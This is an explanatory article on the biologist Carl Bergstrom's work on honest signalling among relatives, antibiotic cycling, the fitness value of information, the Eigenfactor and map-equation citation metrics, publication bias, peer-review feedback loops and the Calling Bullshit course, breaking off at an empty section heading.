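# Carl Bergstrom: his career in evolutionary biology, the study of science and misinformation, and his turn to AI

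## Training and research on signals, bacteria and information

Carl T. Bergstrom is a biologist who works on the theory of evolution and teaches at the University of Washington in Seattle. He builds mathematical models of how information passes between organisms and what happens when the sender and receiver want different things. Readers outside biology more often know him for the Eigenfactor, a score for scientific journals, for his maps of citation networks, or for *Calling Bullshit*, the course and book about misleading uses of data that he wrote with his colleague Jevin West.

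Bergstrom received his bachelor's degree from Harvard in 1993. He worked there with the evolutionary biologist David Haig, according to the biography in Google Play's *Carl T Bergstrom*. He completed a doctorate at Stanford in 1998 under the population geneticist Marcus Feldman. According to Academic Tree's *Carl T. Bergstrom*, an entry in a database of who trained whom, he was at Emory University with the microbiologist Bruce Levin from 1998 to 2001, and at the University of Washington from 2001 onward. He is also an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a complex systems research centre in New Mexico. His profile there, Santa Fe Institute's *Carl Bergstrom*, describes him as studying the flow of information, and on his own website he calls information the unifying theme of his work.

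In biology, the main terms of that theme have exact definitions. A signal is an act or trait that one party produces to change what another party does. A costly signal stays honest because a false one would do the sender more harm than good. Cheap talk takes no effort or resources to send, and it stays honest only where the sender gains nothing by lying. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much a cue reduces uncertainty about the state of the world. One bit cuts the number of equally likely possibilities in half.

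### Why a parent should believe a hungry chick

Bergstrom's thesis, *Game-theoretic models of signalling among relatives*, deals with a problem found in any bird's nest. A chick knows how hungry it is, but its parent does not. The chick also wants more food than the parent, which has other young to feed, would choose to give it. If every chick therefore begs as though it were starving, begging carries no information and parents should ignore it. *Communication and Common Interest* describes the problem more generally. If lying is common, listeners gain nothing from signals and so ignore them, which leaves signallers with nothing to gain by sending them.

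The standard answer in the 1990s was the handicap principle, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. Under this principle, a peacock's tail is believable because a weak peacock could not bear the burden of one. Alan Grafen gave the idea a mathematical form in 1990. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* quotes his conclusion that any character that does signal quality "must be a handicap".

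John Maynard Smith, who had brought game theory into evolutionary biology, devised a small model in 1991 to test the principle on relatives. He named it after Sir Philip Sidney, the Elizabethan soldier who, wounded at Zutphen, gave his water to a comrade in greater need. In the model, a donor can keep a resource or give it to a signaller, and whoever consumes it survives for certain. Giving it away lowers the donor's chance of survival by d. Going without it lowers the signaller's chance by a if the signaller is needy and by a smaller amount, b, if it is healthy, and only the signaller knows which it is. Each party's payoff is its own chance of survival plus r times the other's, where r is their relatedness, which is one half for a parent and its offspring.

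The donor benefits from helping a needy signaller when ra exceeds d, and from refusing a healthy one when rb is below d. The signaller counts its own gain in full (a if needy, b if healthy) but discounts the donor's loss by r, so it benefits from receiving the resource whenever its gain exceeds rd. A signal that doesn't reduce the signaller's fitness is therefore honest when b is below rd and a is above it.

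In one example, the donor and signaller have relatedness r = 0.5, a needy signaller gains a = 0.8 from help, and the donor loses d = 0.3 by giving it. The donor values the needy relative's gain at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, more than its own loss, so it prefers to help. The signaller counts the donor's loss as 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If a healthy signaller would gain only b = 0.1 from help, it has no reason to ask, and signals are honest even when sending them does the signaller no harm. If it would gain b = 0.4, it benefits from lying, but the donor values that gain at only 0.2 and would rather refuse. Honesty then requires a signal that harms its sender. The harm must be more than 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 to deter healthy signallers, and less than 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 so that needy ones still ask.

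Such a signal can be stable without benefiting anyone. In *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann compared the honest equilibrium with one in which nobody signals and the donor guesses. Lachmann, then also at Stanford, became his most frequent collaborator on these questions. If b is still 0.4, 60% of signallers are needy, and the signal has its lowest workable cost of 0.25, a donor without signals would do best to hand over the resource every time. By the paper's formulas, both parties would then do better than with honest signals. The donor's score, its own survival plus half its relative's, would be 1.20 instead of 1.165, and the signaller's would be 1.35 instead of 1.10. The necessary cost depends only on what a healthy signaller would gain by lying, not on how many healthy signallers there are, so a few potential liars can make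 honest signalling just as costly for everyone as many would. In a version with continuous, evenly spread grades of need, Bergstrom and Lachmann found that both parties did worse with costly signals than with guesswork whenever relatedness was below about 0.82. Parents and offspring are well below that threshold, as are full siblings.

This raised the question of how begging with a fitness penalty could have evolved, and the next two papers suggested a possible answer. In earlier models, each grade of need had its own signal. Lachmann and Bergstrom (1998), in *Signalling among Relatives II. Beyond the Tower of Babel*, let several grades share one. For example, if chicks are desperate, needy or healthy, the desperate and needy might give the same call while the healthy stay quiet, or only the desperate might call. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium. Lachmann and Bergstrom proved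 that any grouping can be stable provided that it does not skip a grade, so the desperate and the healthy cannot share a call that the needy do not use. Pooling rare grades with common ones can also sharply reduce the fitness penalty of signalling.

*Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 1998) examined honest signals that cost nothing to send. Such signals had already appeared in the two-state game in cases where donor and signaller agree about who should have the water. Maynard Smith recalled in a filmed interview that they "fell out of the model". Bergstrom and Lachmann showed that free honest signals exist in the game under very general conditions, and that every participant does better with them than with the costly signals theorists had concentrated on. Pooling explains how this can work when need comes in many grades. A chick at some level of hunger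 would neither gain nor lose by asking. If all the hungrier chicks ask and all the better-fed ones keep quiet, none has a reason to switch, and the call need cost nothing. But the parent learns only whether a chick is above or below that level.

The result also mattered for fieldwork. Measurements at the time suggested that begging uses little energy, and some researchers had concluded that signalling theory did not apply to it. According to Bergstrom and Lachmann's analysis, the theory is compatible with begging that uses little energy.

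### Honesty without waste

Even if free signals can pool several types, a signal that reveals an animal's exact quality might still have to be costly, as the handicap principle holds. In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (2001), Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom argued that it does not. In their toy example, an animal can advertise any quality up to its true one for free, but dies if it advertises more. Every animal then advertises exactly its true quality, at no cost. The cost of a false signal deters dishonesty, but an honest sender never incurs it, much as a truthful witness never incurs the penalty for perjury. They also proved that smooth, less drastic cost functions can have the same effect, as long as the cost climbs steeply just past the honest signal. *Separating equilibria in continuous signalling games*, by Bergstrom, Számadó and Lachmann, later gave a general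 method for finding such cases.

Lachmann and colleagues argued that a peacock's tail has to be costly because a peahen can't check a male's quality when she chooses him. That quality shows up only later, if at all, in the survival of her offspring. A male sparrow's black throat patch, which advertises fighting ability, costs almost nothing to grow, but a rival that doubts it can start a fight, and sparrows attack bluffers. From these two cases, they predicted that animals will use low-cost conventional signals when their interests coincide or the receiver can verify the claim, and costly signals otherwise. Human speech is like the sparrow's patch, since words cost almost nothing to produce, their meanings are arbitrary, and listeners can often detect and punish liars.

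The argument has limits, some of which its authors acknowledge. It needs a cost that rises abruptly at the right place, and nothing guarantees one. If the main cost of begging is that the noise attracts predators, the danger is the same for a hungry chick and a well-fed one, and honest begging stays costly. Socially imposed costs add another problem, because a sparrow that misreads an honest badge starts a needless fight. *On the evolutionary stability of zero-cost pooled-equilibrium signals* raises a harder objection to the pooled kind of cheap talk. A desperate chick that shares a call with merely needy ones would gain from a slightly different call that set it apart, so the pool lasts only if something prevents signals from varying in form. Such obstacles are, in the paper's judgement, uncommon in nature.

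Field evidence nonetheless increasingly supports the view that begging signals are coarse and low-cost. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, filmed 24 wild broods of spotless starlings and tested chicks from 25 other nests in the laboratory 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal. Posture and calling together reduced uncertainty about how long a chick had gone without food by less than 5%. Begging reliably separated only the extremes of hunger. This result fits a pooling model much better than one in which each grade of need has its own signal, but it fits equally well with the idea that begging mainly catches a parent's attention. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido also describe the evidence for substantial begging costs in birds as scant.

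Theory has moved in the same direction. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* reworks the classic models, including one of Bergstrom's, and allows for honest signals that cost the sender nothing or even benefit it. The claim that honest signals must be wasteful was close to orthodoxy when Bergstrom began his doctorate, but it now looks like a special case.

### Rotating antibiotics

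Bergstrom's years with Levin led him to study bacteria, and one result of that work influenced hospital practice. Around 2000, many specialists hoped to slow antibiotic resistance by cycling, in which a whole hospital uses one class of drug for some months, switches to another, and later switches back. They hoped that bacteria adapting to one drug would have to start again when the hospital switched to the next.

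Bergstrom, Monique Lo and Marc Lipsitch tested this reasoning with a mathematical model. In *Ecological theory suggests that antimicrobial cycling will not reduce antimicrobial resistance* (2004), they concluded that cycling was unlikely to help and might even make control harder. They favoured mixing, in which a hospital uses several drugs at once and gives different ones to different patients. Bacteria spread between patients far faster than a hospital changes its policy. During a cycle, nearly all treated patients are taking the same drug, so a strain that resists it can flourish until the hospital switches. Under an even mixture of two drugs, each new treated patient is equally likely to be taking either one. The University of Washington's *Cycling antibiotics ineffective, study shows* (2004) explained that bacteria therefore meet a new antibiotic more often under mixing than under cycling.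 In the same article, Bergstrom added that many hospitals already mix unintentionally because individual doctors favour different drugs.

He was careful about what a model could establish. While trials were under way, he said in Infection Control Today's *Promising hospital anti infection strategy probably will not work* that if cycling did succeed, researchers would have to find out why, since "the rationale that we've been using for cycling doesn't hold true".

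Clinical studies since then have had mixed results. *The Ecology of Antibiotic Use in the ICU* (2012) followed two intensive care units that alternated two types of drug every four months. After sixteen months, overall resistance had not changed. Resistant infections rose whenever the units used one of the drugs, cefepime, and fell when they used the other, so the choice of drug seemed to matter more than the schedule. In *Effects of Antibiotic Cycling Policy on Incidence of Healthcare-Associated MRSA* (2019), infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile* did not fall under cycling. The incidence of MRSA, a drug-resistant staphylococcus, rose at the cycling hospital and dropped once the usual policy returned, though resistance to two of the cycled drugs declined in another group of bacteria. However, in *Cycling Empirical Antibiotic Therapy in Hospitals* (2014), Abel zur Wiesch, Kouyos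 and colleagues pooled the clinical studies and found fewer resistant infections under cycling than under standard practice.

As that last finding suggests, the 2004 conclusion depends on a model in which doctors prescribe two drugs without regard to the strain a patient carries. Real doctors change the drug when it fails, and in the models of Abel zur Wiesch and colleagues that adjustment is enough to make cycling useful. *Informed Switching Strongly Decreases the Prevalence of Antibiotic Resistance in Hospital Wards* reports large gains when a hospital uses its own resistance data to decide when to switch. So mixing is probably better than cycling when drugs are chosen without information about resistance, but hospitals can use that information. Official advice has still stayed close to Bergstrom's position. In *Strategies to enhance rational use of antibiotics in hospital*, the German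 Society for Infectious Diseases advises against scheduled cycling as a way to reverse resistance and says that some evidence favours mixing.

### What a cue is worth

In their other long project, Bergstrom and Lachmann studied how much information benefits an organism. Biologists had two measures of information that seemed unrelated. Mutual information is measured in bits, regardless of usefulness, so the time of sunrise on Mars carries as many bits as the time of sunrise on Earth. Behavioural ecologists measured how much a cue improves an animal's expected fitness. In *The fitness value of information*, Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010) showed that for a lineage in an unpredictable environment, mutual information sets an upper limit on the fitness benefit of a cue.

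They start from the fact that growth multiplies across generations. A desert plant, for example, might face wet and dry years with equal probability, and its seeds survive only if they have developed for the kind of year that comes. A lineage that always develops for wet years dies out in the first dry one. Without a forecast, the plant does best by developing half its seeds for each kind of year, so that half survive every year. With a perfect cue, all its seeds match the year and survive, so growth per generation doubles. The cue removes all the uncertainty about the year, which is 1 bit, and doubling growth is also a gain of 1 bit on a base-2 logarithmic scale.

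An imperfect cue works the same way. A cue that is right 80% of the time leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so it carries about 0.28 bits of information. If the plant developed every seed for the predicted kind of year, its lineage would still die out the first time the cue was wrong. The best response is to develop 80% of the seeds for the predicted kind of year and 20% for the other. Then 80% of the seeds survive in four years out of five, and 20% survive in the fifth. Because growth compounds, the relevant average is the geometric mean, 0.8^0.8 × 0.2^0.2, or about 0.61, compared with 0.5 without the cue. The ratio is about 1.21, which is 2^0.28. After ten generations, a lineage that responds to the cue is almost seven times as large as one that does not.

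The number of offspring that a matched seed leaves cancels out of this sum, because it multiplies growth equally with and without the cue. The cue is worth less when the wrong type survives but does poorly. In one of the paper's examples, the plant that suits the first environment scores 5 there and 1 in the other, and its alternative scores 3 in its own environment and 1 in the wrong one. If the two environments are equally likely, a perfect cue still carries 1 bit, but it raises growth by only about 0.65 bits, a factor of 1.56, because mismatched seeds in the uninformed lineage still leave some offspring. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues proved that the benefit can never exceed the mutual information by treating each real type as a blend of imaginary specialists, each able to survive in only one environment. A lineage of these specialists gains exactly the mutual information, and a lineage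 limited to the real types cannot gain more.

Much of the mathematics comes from gambling. In 1956 the engineer John Kelly showed how a bettor who reinvests all his winnings should use a tip. In an earlier preprint, also titled *The fitness value of information*, Bergstrom and Lachmann openly recast a textbook story about a racetrack gambler as a model of evolution. Their contribution was to recognize that natural selection puts lineages in the gambler's position, and to extend Kelly's result to cases where a wrong bet does not lose everything.

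The borrowing also brought in the assumption that every plant meets the same weather and observes the same cue, just as everybody at a racetrack sees the same race. Bergstrom and Lachmann stated this assumption in the preprint, where they set aside risks such as predation that strike individuals separately. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) showed that the limit can fail once chance acts on individuals. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, proved that a signal each organism senses for itself is always worth more on average than its mutual information. For example, if each of the desert plant's seeds makes its own forecast, right 80% of the time and independently of the others, then 80% of the seeds are correct every year, whatever the weather, and no year is a disaster. Growth rises by a factor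 of 1.6, or about 0.68 bits, although the cue carries only 0.28 bits. The limit therefore applies to a drought forecast that a whole population shares, but not to a chemical trace that each cell samples on its own.

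## Measuring and modelling science: Eigenfactor, network maps and peer review

Bergstrom's work on journals began with their prices. In the late 1990s, while Carl was a graduate student, his father, the economist Ted Bergstrom, received more requests to review papers than he could meet. To decide which journals to help, Ted listed them by price per article. The list angered him because large commercial publishers were using scholars' free labour and then charging their universities heavily. The two later collaborated on a public list of prices for about 5,000 journals, according to *Ted & Carl Bergstrom*, a profile by SPARC, a coalition that promotes open access to research.

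Carl Bergstrom already favoured open-source software and saw no sense in limiting access to research results. He told SPARC that information differs from "steel or shoes or apples" and need not follow the economic conventions for physical goods. As long as people still have a reason to produce it, readers don't have to pay for each copy.

To judge whether a journal was worth its price, a librarian also needed some measure of its influence. The usual measure was the impact factor, the average number of citations in a given year to articles the journal had published in the previous two years. West, Bergstrom and Bergstrom (2010) objected in *The Eigenfactor Metrics* that the impact factor gives a citation from a leading journal the same weight as one from a rarely cited journal. It also favours fields where papers have long reference lists and are cited quickly, and it is a poor guide to any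 single paper. In 2005, *Nature* reported that a quarter of its papers accounted for 89% of its impact factor. Even so, impact factors were affecting hiring, promotion and funding.

Bergstrom founded the Eigenfactor Project in January 2007 with Jevin West, then in the same biology department, according to CSU East Bay Library's *Eigenfactor*. The project began the collaboration that later produced *Calling Bullshit*. In his blog post *Eigenfactor*, Cosma Shalizi (2007) credited West and Ben Althouse with most of the code and hard work behind the new site. That June, SPARC (2007) named Ted and Carl Bergstrom SPARC Innovators for their work on journal prices and on assessing the value of research.

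### A reader in an endless library

The Eigenfactor scores journals by their citations, giving more weight to citations from influential journals. The influence of those journals depends on citations too, a circularity that Google's PageRank algorithm also handles for web pages. Pinski and Narin had applied a similar idea to journals in 1976. West and the Bergstroms explained their version with an imaginary researcher who spends eternity in a library. She opens a journal, picks a reference at random, walks to the journal it cites, and repeats the process. The more time she spends at a journal, the more influential it is.

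*Ten good reasons to use the Eigenfactor metrics* (Franceschet, 2010) explains the calculation step by step. It starts from a table of the citations that journals make in one year to articles from the previous five years, a window long enough for slow-moving fields such as mathematics. The algorithm ignores a journal's citations to itself, so editors cannot use them to raise its score. It then divides each remaining count by the citing journal's total, so that each journal's counts add up to one, however long its reference lists are.

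Suppose there are only three journals. A cites B 100 times, B cites A and C 50 times each, and C cites A 10 times. By raw counts, B leads with 100 citations, followed by A with 60 and C with 50. The random reader always goes from A to B and from C to A, and from B she is equally likely to go to A or C. B's share of her time therefore equals A's, C's share is half of B's, and A's is half of B's plus all of C's. This gives A 40%, B 40% and C 20%. A ties with B because C cites only A, so A receives C's entire 20% from just 10 citations, as much as it receives from B's 50.

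These shares are a steady state, so another step of the walk leaves them unchanged. Mathematicians call such a set of shares an eigenvector, hence the name of the score. In a real network, the reader could get stuck in a group of journals that cite only one another. The algorithm therefore has her follow a reference 85% of the time and otherwise jump to a random journal, chosen with probability proportional to the number of articles it publishes. She always jumps if a journal cites no others.

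In the last step, the algorithm weights the citations by the steady-state shares and scales the results to add up to 100. This step leaves out the jumps, so a journal that nobody cites scores zero however much it publishes. If A, B and C publish equal numbers of articles, their final scores are 40.9, 39.7 and 19.4, close to the result without jumps.

*Nature* had the highest Eigenfactor score of some 7,600 journals in 2006, at 1.99. Big journals tend to score higher, so the project also divides each journal's score by its number of articles and scales the result so that the average article has a value of 1. This measure, called Article Influence, is the one to compare with the impact factor. The two can rank a field's journals very differently. West and colleagues found no economics journals in the top 400 by impact factor but 31 by Article Influence.

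Thomson Reuters added Eigenfactor scores to its *Journal Citation Reports*, the standard source of impact factors, by February 2009. At the same time, it introduced a five-year impact factor and another that omitted self-citations, two features that had set the Eigenfactor apart. In *Eigenfactor* (2021), Fraumann, D'Souza and Holmberg noted that the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment suggests the score as an alternative to the impact factor, but that nobody knows how widely evaluators use it. The score is also difficult to check because, although the method is public, rerunning it requires an index of tens of thousands of journals, as The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, pointed out in 2015.

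### Hamburgers and citation counts

Philip Davis, a communication researcher at Cornell, questioned whether the weighting made much difference. In *Eigenfactor* (2008), he compared 165 medical journals and found a correlation of 0.95 between their Eigenfactor scores and their plain citation counts. The top three journals were the same on both measures. He concluded that popularity and prestige provide "very similar information".

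In *Big Macs and Eigenfactor Scores*, West, Bergstrom and Bergstrom (2010) answered with an example from economics. Across 22 countries, the correlation between the hourly wage and the price of a Big Mac, both in local currency, is 0.99. Yet an average worker earns the price of a Big Mac in seven minutes in Denmark and nearly two hours in China. The correlation is so high mainly because some currencies have much smaller units than others. Journal size has the same effect on citation measures. Over five years, one journal in the data published 13 articles and another published 31,045, and larger journals have higher totals on every measure. Even if the per-article measures were unrelated, the totals would still correlate at about 0.6.

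West and the Bergstroms then divided each journal's Eigenfactor by its citations. The standard deviation of this ratio was 71% of its mean, whereas the ratio would hardly vary if the two measures gave the same information. On average it was 49% higher for social science journals than for science journals. Among the medical journals, *PLoS Medicine* ranked 31 places higher by Eigenfactor than by citations, and *Aviation, Space, and Environmental Medicine* ranked 30 places lower.

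The reply argues convincingly that a high correlation does not make two measures interchangeable, but it is weaker on Davis's narrower question about medical journals. Journal size cannot explain the agreement he found there, since even the per-article measures in that field have a correlation of 0.954. The differences that West and colleagues reported are real, but not all of them come from giving influential journals more weight. Davis's citation counts covered articles of any age, whereas the Eigenfactor covers only five years, which helps a young journal such as *PLoS Medicine*, launched in 2004. West and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that a five-year count would have matched the Eigenfactor more closely.

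### Finding communities by compression

Bergstrom and Martin Rosvall used the same random reader to draw maps of science. They wanted to find communities in a network, such as the journals that make up a field, without deciding in advance what the fields were. *Maps of random walks on complex networks reveal community structure* (Rosvall and Bergstrom, 2007) treats this as a compression problem, in which the best division of a network is the one that gives the shortest description of a random walk on it.

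Their analogy is a street map. Every American city can have its own Main Street because most journeys stay within one city, and the name is clear once the traveller knows which city she is in. Similarly, a two-level description of a walk gives each community a unique name but reuses short names for the places inside it. This makes the description shorter if the walker stays in each community for a long time. If she often moves between communities, the extra community names cancel out the saving.

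The map equation gives the average number of bits needed to describe one step under a division M of the network:

L(M) = q × H(Q) + Σ pᵢ × H(Pᵢ)

Here q is the probability that a step takes the walker into a different community, and H(Q) is the average number of bits needed to name the community it enters. In the sum over communities, pᵢ is the rate at which the description uses community i's internal names, including one that marks an exit, and H(Pᵢ) is the average length of those names in bits. H is entropy, the theoretical minimum for the average name length when common items get short names and rare items get long ones.

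For example, if the walker visits eight places equally often, naming each one separately takes 3 bits per step. If the places form two groups of four and the walker changes groups on only one step in ten, the two-level description needs about 2.6 bits, so dividing them shortens the description. If she moves between all eight at random, she changes groups half the time and the same division needs about 3.9 bits, so treating all eight as one community gives the shorter description. In Rosvall and Bergstrom's example, with 25 places, the best division reduced the description from 4.50 to 3.05 bits per step.

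A computer cannot check every possible division of a large network, so their program searches for a good one. They applied it to 6,128 journals and more than 6.4 million citations made in 2004, and it found 88 fields. The random reader spent 26% of her time in molecular biology, which had 723 journals, and 0.064% in tribology, the study of friction, which had seven. Applied fields tended to cite basic sciences more than basic sciences cited them. Rosvall and Bergstrom wrote that their only subjective contribution was to name the fields, but they had also left out *Science*, *Nature* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. These journals cover so many subjects that including them would have made separate disciplines look more closely connected.

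The method suits networks in which something moves along the links. When no path is longer than one step, it puts everything into a single community, even if the links form a clear pattern. For such networks, Rosvall and Bergstrom recommended considering other methods, such as modularity, which compares the weight of links inside each group with the weight expected by chance.

### How a false claim becomes a fact

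Bergstrom has also modelled how results get into the published literature, which rankings and maps take as given. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) examines how often scientists come to accept a false claim as fact, or canonization. Bergstrom and the statistician Kevin Gross were its joint senior authors.

In the model, researchers test one claim repeatedly. Some tests give the wrong result, either positive for a false claim or negative for a true one. Journals publish all the positive results but only a fraction of the negative ones. Readers update their belief after each publication by the rules of probability, but they do not account for the unpublished negative results. Testing stops when belief is high enough for scientists to accept the claim as fact or low enough for them to reject it.

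If tests are positive 60% of the time when a claim is true and 5% of the time when it is false, a positive result multiplies readers' odds on the claim by 12. A negative result multiplies them by about 0.42 (40% against 95%). On average, a hundred tests of a false claim produce 5 positive and 95 negative results. If journals publish all the positive results but only a tenth of the negative ones, readers see 5 positives and 9.5 negatives, and their odds on the false claim rise about 67-fold. If journals publish a fifth of the negative results, readers see 19 of them, and the odds fall about 55-fold. Nissen and colleagues found that, with these error rates and strict standards of evidence, a false claim is likely to be accepted as fact unless negative results are at least 20% as likely as positive ones to be published.

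Real rates can be lower than that. In a set of registered antidepressant trials that the paper cites, 37 of 38 positive studies were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative studies were published as negative. Demanding more evidence does not necessarily help, because when each publication tends to push belief the wrong way, more publications push it further. P-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, makes the problem worse. If the actual false-positive rate is 25% but readers believe it is 5%, false claims can become accepted as facts even when journals publish everything. The problem shrinks if journals become more willing to publish negative results as a claim gains acceptance, which they may do because such results are then surprising.

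Richard McElreath and Paul Smaldino argued in 2015 that publishing only some results can have advantages. Nissen and colleagues replied that part of this advantage seemed to come from assuming that readers consider only the number of positive results minus the number of negative ones. On that measure, a single negative result is equivalent to three positives and four negatives. But if false positives are very rare and false negatives are common, the record with three positives is strong evidence for the claim.

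The 2016 result depends on readers not knowing how many negative results go unpublished. In the example above, when journals publish a tenth of the negatives, 94% of published tests of a true claim are positive, compared with 34% for a false one. A reader who knew the publication rate could easily tell true claims from false ones. Nissen and colleagues answer that researchers can rarely estimate that rate accurately. They also acknowledge that real scientists may abandon a doubtful claim before settling it, and that a false claim accepted as fact will eventually conflict with other facts.

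### The peer-review loop

Bergstrom and Gross returned to scientists' incentives in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (2026) to study why editors are struggling to find reviewers. They start from the fact that authors also judge their own papers. Submitting to a top journal takes time and effort, so scientists often don't send it their weak papers. Submission is therefore some evidence of a paper's quality, much like a costly signal in Bergstrom's early work.

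They adapted Jérôme Adda and Marco Ottaviani's model of grant competitions. In their version, an elite journal has room for a fixed share of a community's papers, and a mega-journal publishes the rest. The quality of papers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Authors have a private but imperfect sense of how good their papers are, and reviewers' scores also contain errors. Authors submit to the elite journal when the reward for acceptance, multiplied by their chance of getting it, outweighs the drawbacks of submitting, including the delay after a rejection. The journal sets the lowest acceptable review score so that the accepted papers exactly fill its space.

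In the paper's main illustration, the journal accepts 20% of papers and the reward is five times the cost of submitting, so authors submit if their chance of acceptance is more than one in five. When the errors of authors and reviewers both have a standard deviation of 1, about 55% of authors submit in the model. If the reviewers' errors double, about 66% submit, because a weaker paper has a better chance of a lucky review. If the reward doubles instead, about 74% submit.

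Bergstrom and Gross first treat the accuracy of reviews as fixed, then let it depend on the number of submissions. When more papers arrive, editors must ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less suitable ones, and reviews become less accurate. More authors then take a chance on submitting, which adds to the load again. In the paper's examples, this loop settles at a new level, with more submissions and worse reviews than the original change would have caused alone. The loop also prolongs temporary surges, and they suggest this may be a reason why a change in reviewers' behaviour after the COVID-19 pandemic has lasted.

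Multiple elite journals increase the load because authors can resubmit rejected papers elsewhere. In the numerical example, readers get better papers, but authors and reviewers are worse off. Bergstrom and Gross also consider an extreme case in which authors know exactly how good their papers are and can resubmit as often as they like. Authors then submit only the best 20% of papers, all of which are eventually accepted. Peer review affects which papers appear only by making rejection common enough to deter authors from submitting weaker ones. If the reward for publication is five times the burden of each submission, the weakest of the submitted papers needs five submissions on average.

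Bergstrom and Gross examine several remedies:

- **Rejection without review.** At the values they tried, this helps authors, readers and reviewers when a journal has its own pool of reviewers. Journals that share a pool will use it too little, because each bears only part of the cost of tiring reviewers out.
- **Higher submission costs.** These would discourage weak submissions, but fees favour authors at wealthy institutions, and journals that compete for authors have reason to keep costs low.
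- **Payment for reviewers.** This could break the loop by letting journals recruit more good reviewers as submissions rise. Recent trials of modest payments sped up reviewing, though payment might also put off people who now volunteer.
- **Less repeated reviewing.** Editors could judge revised papers themselves, and journals could pass on their reviews of rejected papers.
- **Smaller rewards for publishing in top journals.** This would reduce submissions, but Bergstrom and Gross are unsure whether science as a whole would benefit.

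The model treats the quality of a paper as fixed, although authors may put less work into a paper if they expect careless reviews or a chance to revise. Its measure of readers' welfare leaves out delays. Its values are illustrative rather than estimated from data, so the paper shows how such a loop could work but not how much of the reviewer shortage it explains. Simpler causes also contribute. The number of papers has grown by about 5% a year since 1952, faster than the number of university faculty, and preprints have removed one attraction of reviewing, an early look at unpublished work.

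The model's equations do not include AI. In the introduction, Bergstrom and Gross mention that researchers have studied whether AI can complement human review, including large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They describe the debate over whether machine review is appropriate as unsettled and add that some reviewers use LLMs even where journals or conferences forbid it. In a separate statement, they say that they used ChatGPT to help with code, spot-check numerical results and find some references, and that the text and mathematical results are their own. They do not model what happens if AI makes papers easier to prepare. But the reward and the cost affect the model only through their ratio, so halving the cost would have the same effect as doubling the reward. In the example above, the submission rate would again rise from about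 55% to 74%.

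## Teaching about misinformation and commenting on COVID-19

In 2015 Bergstrom and Jevin West, his partner on the Eigenfactor, began planning a course on misleading uses of data. They write in their *Frequently Asked Questions* that they were frustrated by how credulous scientific journals and newspapers were about research results. The idea began as a joke, according to *How's Your BS Detector?* (Joseph, 2023). West said he was planning to teach a course on big data, and Bergstrom replied that he would then have to teach one "calling bullshit on big data". West offered to teach it with him.

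Bergstrom and Jevin West worked in different colleges of the University of Washington, which had no way to approve a course shared between the two. So they put their syllabus online, expecting a few friends to read it, and an influential blogger made it famous overnight. When EdSurge (2017) reported on the website that January, the course was still waiting for approval. The university offered a one-credit version that spring, and its 180 seats filled in a minute. A three-credit version followed in the autumn, and the course is now officially titled *Data Reasoning in a Digital World*. Their book, *Calling Bullshit: The Art of Skepticism in a Data-Driven World*, came out in 2020 and had sold about 100,000 copies by 2023. At a lecture in Sydney that year, Bergstrom's host said that more than 200 universities taught the course (UNSW Centre for Ideas, *The Art of Scepticism in a Data-Driven World*,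 2023). These numbers are evidence of demand, but they don't measure whether students get better at spotting bad claims.

Bergstrom and West's *Syllabus* lists twelve modules, including causality, statistical traps, publication bias and the ethics of criticising a colleague in public. In one assignment, students make graphics from worldwide health data. One group argues for single-payer healthcare, another argues against it, and a third tries to present the objective truth. Bergstrom told Joseph that the first two groups learn how easy it is to tell a biased story, and the third learns how hard it is to find the truth in a complicated dataset.

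### What counts as bullshit

"Bullshit" was already a technical term in philosophy. In his essay *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshitters from liars. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to avoid it, while Cardiff University's *Bullshit You Can Believe In* (2018) summarizes Frankfurt's bullshitter as someone who does not care whether what he says is true.

Bergstrom and West (2020), in *Calling Bullshit Chapter 03*, keep this indifference to truth in their account of bullshit and add an explanation of how it works on its audience. The bullshitter tries to persuade or impress people by distracting, overwhelming or intimidating them, whether with words, statistics or graphics. They take part of this explanation from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who described how authors protect their claims with citations, jargon and procedures that few readers can check.

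One of Bergstrom and West's examples seems to depart from Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A friend who is late because he was watching videos blames the traffic, then adds a stalled bus, a collision and a blocked lane. Bergstrom and West call the excuse about traffic a lie and the added details bullshit, because the details make the lie harder to challenge. But the friend knows that all of it is false, so by Frankfurt's standard he is arguably lying throughout.

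They use the phrase "calling bullshit" even more broadly, for publicly rejecting anything objectionable, including honest mistakes. Bergstrom has also come to use the noun "bullshit" more loosely. In a 2022 *Science* profile, excerpted by Antonio (2022) in *Carl Bergstrom in Science Magazine on his efforts for countering misinformation*, he uses it as an umbrella term for falsehoods that spread online, whether or not anyone means to deceive. That would include falsehoods shared by people who sincerely believe them, which the book's definition excludes.

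The course also teaches Brandolini's law, a rule of thumb that refuting bullshit takes roughly ten times as much energy as producing it. The Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini posted it on Twitter in January 2013. The law implies that catching liars, which helps keep human speech honest, takes a lot of effort.

Students who learn to detect subtle bullshit in the course also learn to make it, a problem Bergstrom and West acknowledge. They reply that refuting bullshit need not always take ten times as much effort as inventing it, because bullshit spreads less easily among people who expect it and is easier to remove when they know how to refute it. Their reply depends on the course helping critics more than bullshitters. If it halved the work of both, the ratio would stay the same.

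### Checking a claim from outside the black box

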